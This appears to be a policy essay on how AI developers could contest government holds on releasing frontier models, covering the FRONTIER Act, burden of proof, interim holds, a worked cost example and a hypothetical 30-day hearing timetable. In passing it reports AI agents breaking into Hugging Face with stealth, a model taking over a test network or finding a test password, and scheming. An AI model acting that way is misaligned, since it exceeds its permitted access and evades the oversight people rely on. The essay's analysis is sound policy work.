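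Anthropic argues that publishing safety practices is no longer enough, because models are improving too fast. It cites Mythos Preview, which it says found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. That claim is Anthropic's own, but AISI's tests also showed a large jump in ability. The example supports some control over who gets access first, but it is weaker evidence for a government veto, because Anthropic restricted access without one.

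The FAA is a less reassuring model than supporters sometimes suggest. *Certified Safe* praises its record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. But the FAA also certified Boeing's 737 MAX after leaving much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Two of the planes crashed abroad, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congress could give an AI regulator a veto and still get little protection if the regulator depended on the developer's tests.

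### Can independent evaluators replace a veto?

An intermediate option is to use independent evaluators who cannot veto a release. They can disagree in public, so a developer that gets a poor assessment from one can ask another to check it. No single mistake or political order can stop the model. Customers, insurers and courts put pressure on the developer instead, because they can read the reviews and decide how much weight to give them.

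This works only if the evaluators are independent and competent. Developers would normally choose and pay them, and might look for the least demanding one. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. Random assignment would make a favourable review more convincing. But a developer would need a way to object to an evaluator who also worked for a rival, and the framework describes only general rules on conflicts of interest.

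Khan doubts that a private market is necessary. Governments usually license private assessors when officials have too much work to do it all themselves, but only about five companies develop frontier models. She argues that government staff could assess the models directly and would be easier to keep independent of the companies. However, this would be a disadvantage for a developer contesting a finding, because the same government would produce the evidence and decide what to do about it. A private assessor's report at least comes from outside the agency.

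The FRONTIER Act combines private assessors with a government veto. An assessor that thinks a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary decides whether to issue an order. The secretary can also act without a referral, even if the under secretary for AI security disagrees. A favourable assessment would therefore give a developer good evidence but no guarantee that it could release the model. Anthropic's option of limiting the agency to an evaluator's findings would protect the developer better, but it would slow the government down when the evaluator had missed something.

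The case for a veto is strongest for models that anyone can download, because nobody can reliably take them back. If a company keeps a model on its own servers, it can add a filter or withdraw the model when a problem appears, although a fast attack could still do serious damage first. A law could require approval before a downloadable model is released, and rely on assessors and an emergency power for models that stay on a company's servers. Critics would reply that this would burden open models most, and that their developers often have the least money to contest a finding.

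Even if Congress rejected a new pre-release review, developers might still not be free to release their models, since the government needed only export-control law to stop Fable 5. A narrow veto with written reasons, a deadline and an independent judge could be easier to contest than a restriction under that law. But the new procedure would help developers much less if officials could still bypass it with a private letter under export-control law. To prevent this, Congress would have to make the new procedure the only way to restrict a model's release because of its dangerous capabilities.

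## Who should carry the burden of proof, and what happens to the model meanwhile?

The FRONTIER Act would make it harder for officials to avoid a hearing by sending a private letter. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order from the commerce secretary. But officials could still give a different reason, and the rule might not cover it. In his letter about Fable 5, for example, Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military-intelligence users would obtain the model.

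A right to a hearing also means little until the law settles who has to persuade the decision-maker, how strong the proof must be, whether release is on hold during the dispute, and what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. The more these rules favour the developer over the government, the more often dangerous models will be released and the less often safe ones will be kept off the market.

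### Who has to persuade whom

The burden of persuasion decides close cases. Suppose a retest is ambiguous and the experts still disagree. The developer can release the model if the government bears the burden, but the model stays on hold if the developer bears it.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that receives an emergency order can ask for an expedited administrative hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order. The developer can then go to federal court. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different bill, which would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing a Reuters story, reports that a company could challenge that decision in federal court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September. If the final bill doesn't assign the burden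 of proof, the company will probably carry it, because whoever sues normally has to prove the case.

The main argument for putting the burden of proof on the government is that a developer can hardly prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Even hundreds of failures in a row at one task cannot rule out a later success, and a dangerous capability covers many tasks. Another argument is that the government has the records of its own test.

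On the other hand, the developer built the model, has usually tested it far more than anyone else and wants to profit from releasing it. Companies in several dangerous industries already have to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and says healthcare and high-rise building safety have since adopted it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how safety cases might work for AI under a treaty. Developers would write them, and an international body would approve or reject them.

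However, safety cases for AI are becoming harder to write. The simplest kind is an inability argument, which holds that the model could not cause the harm even without any controls. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) predicts that such arguments will probably stop working for the most capable systems, citing the stealth that OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face. A developer could instead argue that its model is aligned and so would not cause harm anywhere, but the researchers knew of no such case. The remaining arguments, about safeguards and oversight, are also difficult to prove. If developers had to prove safety to a demanding standard, some of the most capable models might never pass, whether or not they were dangerous.

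A law could avoid this by separating the duty to produce evidence from the burden of persuasion. The developer would have to hand over a safety case and all its relevant test results. The government would then have to convince the decision-maker that a specific claim in the safety case was wrong, such as the claim that the filters stop novices from getting help with a virus. This division seems fair for a model that stays on the company's servers. The case for putting the burden of persuasion on the developer is stronger for a model that anyone can download, because nobody can undo a mistaken release.

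### How strong the proof must be

In most American civil cases, a party wins if its claim is more likely than not to be true. Some claims require "clear and convincing evidence", a considerably higher standard. Courts attach no official percentage to it, though lawyers sometimes think of it as roughly 75%.

The sponsor's summary of the FRONTIER Act does not state how strong the secretary's proof must be. The bill's text, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), would require people who suffer serious injury and sue a licensed assessor to prove wilful misconduct by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence. If the secretary also had to meet that standard, fewer safe models would face restrictions, but officials would have to let through a greater number of dangerous ones.

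The definition of danger can matter as much as the standard of proof. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable, material risk" of mass harm, so the secretary could prove that it is more likely than not that a material risk exists, even if the harm itself is quite unlikely. Even if a developer persuaded Congress to adopt a high standard of proof, it could still lose most of its cases under a loose definition.

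Treating past events and predictions separately may help. "More likely than not" is a reasonable standard for deciding what has already happened, such as whether the model took over the test network without a leaked password. For predictions, such as whether criminals would use the model to attack a hospital, the law could set how likely the harm must be to justify a hold. That threshold may reasonably be well below 50%.

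### The model during the dispute

Without an interim hold, the public may already be using a dangerous model by the time the government wins. But if the model is safe, the developer loses sales during the hold and customers go without a useful product. Officials can also allow a limited release in the meantime, as they did with GPT-5.6, so that at least some defenders benefit.

The FRONTIER Act would allow shorter holds on weaker evidence. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days unless the secretary renews it with a fresh finding. The secretary must also lift an order early once its conditions are met or the risk has passed. Allowing only a short hold when the evidence is weak is sensible,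 because a mistaken hold does less damage if it is short.

An expiry date protects a developer only if renewal is difficult. The US Energy Department can order power plants to keep running in an emergency. An order that conflicts with environmental law lasts at most 90 days, but the department can renew it as often as it considers necessary. National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE* reports that the department issued 21 such emergency orders between 1977 and 2024 and 61 in the last two years. One of them kept a Michigan coal plant available past its planned retirement, until the D.C. Circuit rejected the department's view of what counts as an emergency. The FRONTIER Act requires a fresh finding, which is a better safeguard as long as the secretary can't simply copy the old one.

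Informal holds are even harder to end because they have no expiry date. Before the June executive order, the White House refused to let Anthropic give more companies access to Mythos, and Anthropic complied. thezvi, who described this in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, doubted that the White House had the legal authority to refuse.

If officials miss a deadline, the law can release the model automatically, as OpenAI's blueprint would, or keep it on hold. Automatic release gives officials a reason to finish, while a hold is safer when they are overworked. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes furthest toward a hold. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists,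 and developers can't control when that happens.

### When is a hearing worth its cost?

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how these choices affect each other. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the danger is real. Releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 100, permanently holding back a safe one causes a loss of 20, and a hearing causes a loss of 2, including the effect of the delay. Correct decisions add no loss.

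Without a hearing, a government that always holds the model is wrong 70% of the time, with an average loss of 0.7 × 20 = 14. One that always releases it is wrong 30% of the time, with an average loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30, so always holding is the better policy of the two.

Suppose a hearing is equally good at recognising dangerous and safe models. If it is always wrong, the average loss from its mistakes is 30 + 14 = 44, and if it is wrong a tenth of the time, the average loss is 4.4.

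| Policy | Calculation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always release | 0.3 × 100 | 30 |
| Always hold | 0.7 × 20 | 14 |
| Hearing that is right 90% of the time | 2 + 0.1 × 44 | 6.4 |
| Hearing that is right 70% of the time | 2 + 0.3 × 44 | 15.2 |

Compared with holding every model without a hearing, a hearing that is 90% accurate cuts the total loss by more than half, but one that is 70% accurate increases it. The break-even accuracy is about 73%, where the hearing's mistakes account for a loss of 12 and the hearing itself for a loss of 2. Nobody has measured how accurate hearings about AI models are, so supporters of contest rights can't assume that these hearings would exceed 73%.

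The result depends heavily on how much harm a wrong release would do. If that harm is 1,000 instead of 100, the expected loss from always holding the model is still 14, but the expected loss from a hearing that is right 90% of the time rises to 33.4. A hearing would have to be right about 96% of the time to be better than always holding. Officials who fear a pandemic and developers who expect a few extra software break-ins may therefore disagree about whether to hold hearings, even if they agree on how accurate hearings are.

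A more cautious hearing could still be worthwhile. Such a hearing, perhaps one where the developer bears the burden of persuasion, might recognise 98% of dangerous models but only 60% of safe ones. It would be right only about 71% of the time overall. Yet if a wrong release counts as a loss of 1,000, its average loss is 13.6, slightly less than that of always holding and far less than that of the 90% hearing. A developer could reasonably prefer it to no hearing, since it would allow the release of most safe models.

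"More likely than not" is a poor standard for predictions of harm. With the original numbers, holding a model does less harm on average than releasing it whenever the chance of danger is above one in six, or about 17%. A model with a 40% chance of being dangerous would be released under a more-likely-than-not standard, although releasing it does 40 units of harm on average and holding it does 12. A 50% standard is right only if holding back a safe model is as bad as releasing a dangerous one. A 75% standard implies that it is three times as bad, which few people would accept for a risk of mass death.

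Developers can object that officials would be guessing whether the chance of danger exceeds 17%. They have a point, since the two sides disagree about exactly that chance, and a nervous official can always find a reason to put it above 17%. This is a good reason to make the government prove the underlying test results to a higher standard, and to keep holds short when the evidence is weak.

The same numbers can help decide what should happen to the model when officials miss a deadline. Suppose that officials miss the deadline in one case in five and that the hearing is right 90% of the time in the others. The average loss is 11.5 if the model is released after a missed deadline and 8.3 if it stays on hold. But officials have less reason to hurry under an automatic hold. If the hold led them to miss more than about half of their deadlines, automatic release would have the lower average loss.

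### A contest in 30 days

The following timetable is hypothetical. It fits the main parts of a contest into 30 days, counting weekends:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agency sends a written finding that names the model version, the threshold and the evidence. An interim hold begins. |
| 2–4 | The agency discloses its logs, prompts and scoring rule, with secret items going only to approved experts. The developer discloses its own results on the same capability, including bad ones. |
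| 5 | The two sides list the facts they dispute and settle the terms of a retest. An independent decision-maker resolves anything they can't agree on. |
| 6–13 | A neutral body runs the retest. |
| 14–18 | Experts exchange reports and replies, then write a joint list of what they still disagree about. |
| 19 | Each side has half a day to question the other's witnesses about that list. |
| 20–23 | The decision-maker writes a decision with reasons. |
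| 24–30 | The losing side can make an urgent appeal. The interim hold lapses after day 30 unless a judge extends it once, for a fixed period. |

Many contests would end sooner. If the logs disclosed on day 4 show that the model found a password on the test machine, the agency can fix the machine, run the test again and perhaps withdraw its finding. If the retest confirms the result on day 13, the developer may prefer to spend the remaining time improving its safeguards.

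Eight days should be enough to repeat a cyber test, since many copies can run at once, but it is far too short for an experiment like the eight-week trial of novices in a biology laboratory. In a dispute about biological uplift, either the experts would have to work mainly from existing evidence, or the developer would have to accept a longer hold in return for a better experiment.

Some developers would find the timetable too fast. Before fining a company, the EU gives it at least 21 days just to answer preliminary findings. A small firm might need that long to find an expert, so developers should be able to ask for more time. A developer is unlikely to ask for more than it needs while its model is on hold.

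Thirty days is a long time in this field, though. Epoch AI counted 17 models that took the lead on its capabilities index between February 2024 and June 2026, and they kept it for a median of about seven weeks. A 30-day hold would take up about three-fifths of that. Releases have also become more frequent. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker showing that a leading lab's new frontier models came a median of 49 days apart in the first part of 2026, compared with about 170 days in 2023.

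The FRONTIER Act's holds look long compared with the time a model typically leads. A 45-day provisional order lasts almost as long as the median lead, and only two of the 17 models, o1 and o1-mini, led for more than 90 days. However, Epoch counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. Counting only clear differences would lengthen several of the leads moderately. A company can also keep most of its customers after losing first place on an index, so these figures probably overstate the harm from a month's delay.

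If a contest began only after the 30 days of government access under Executive Order 14409, the access period and the contest together would last longer than the median lead. A developer could shorten the delay by submitting its model earlier, while still developing the product, but it might then have to argue about a version it no longer planned to release.

Delay also makes a hearing harder to justify. If a month's hold raised the invented cost of a hearing from 2 to 7, the accuracy needed to break even would rise from 73% to 84%.

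### Objections to strong contest rights

Developers know much more about their models than assessors do, and could use a contest to present only their best results. A law can make full disclosure a condition of the hearing and let the decision-maker assume that a missing result was unfavourable. The FRONTIER Act would give private assessors access to the largest developers' staff, systems and unredacted records. A developer that refused access, or left something material out of its reply to an assessment, could face a fine of up to $1 million a day.

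These rules don't help if nobody outside the company knows that a test took place. Medical researchers face a similar problem with unpublished trials, and many now have to register a trial before it starts. Developers could likewise log every test of a dangerous capability before running it. A company determined to lie could still hide a test, but it would have to break the rule deliberately, and a former employee could expose it.

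Rich companies could also wear an agency down with experts and motions. Their incentive to do so depends largely on whether the model is on hold during the dispute. A developer that can sell its model in the meantime benefits from delay, whereas one that can't wants a quick decision. Limits on the number of documents, retests and days of questioning would also help, and would protect small developers, which can't afford a long case even if they are right.

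Large companies would keep their advantage even if developers had no formal rights. Neil Chilson, a critic of AI regulation whom thezvi cites, argues that informal decisions can be even worse than formal rules because they favour insiders. De Mooy, who accepts that pre-release review is reasonable in principle, also warns that official discretion depends on relationships. A start-up probably needs a hearing more than a company whose chief executive can phone a cabinet secretary.

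The shortage of public assessors is a more serious problem. If five developers each released a frontier model every 49 days, there would be about 37 releases a year. If the government restricted one in ten and every developer objected, it would face about four contests a year, which a small team could probably manage. If it restricted half, it would face 18 or 19, and some would overlap. Assessors would then have less time to test new models, and rushed hearings might not be accurate enough to be worth holding.

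*Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, by thezvi, quotes Representative Lori Trahan, who argues that the government cannot verify every model itself and should accredit private organisations to work inside the labs. Private assessors could run most retests, but some retests would require access to secret test items, and the few firms able to do the work may already have the developer as a client. An agency could also reduce contests by publishing clear thresholds, so that fewer developers are surprised by a finding.

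The people whom a dangerous model might harm are not parties to a dispute between a company and a government. Officials are supposed to represent them, but officials who want to please the industry may give up too easily. The DDT hearing included an environmental group, and a hearing on a model could similarly accept written evidence from hospitals or biosecurity researchers. A stronger option would be a public advocate with the right to appeal against a release. Each additional party would slow the process. People who would benefit from a model are not parties either, including the customers who lost access to Fable 5 in June.

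Publication would give outsiders at least some influence. The FRONTIER Act requires the largest developers to publish a redacted copy of each regular assessment report within 30 days. The under secretary can review a redaction that looks too broad, including at the request of the federal attorney general or a participating state's attorney general. The bill's review procedure gives researchers and the public no right to request a review.

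Finally, while a model's release is on hold, the developer's staff can still use it to write code or train a successor, a thief can still steal its weights, and a test can still go wrong, as happened at OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's framework includes automated research among its four catastrophic risks because such research could speed up the other three, and it can take place entirely inside a company. In the invented example, if using a dangerous model internally caused a tenth of the loss that releasing it would, the average loss from always holding would be 17 instead of 14.

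*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an example in which a developer makes separate safety cases for using a model in its own research and for offering it to the public. Google DeepMind once argued that its model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims, but limited that claim to use within Google. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* points out that customers who acquire a model do not get the oversight that surrounds it at the company, so safe internal use doesn't establish that the model can be released to the public. For the same reason, a finding that a model is too dangerous to release doesn't establish that its developer must stop using it.

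The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary restrict internal use as well. But the developer needs to run the model to repeat the government's test and improve the model's safeguards, so an order that shut out every employee would leave the developer unable to contest the finding properly. A better order would let a few named engineers work with the model on an isolated network, with logs that both sides can read.
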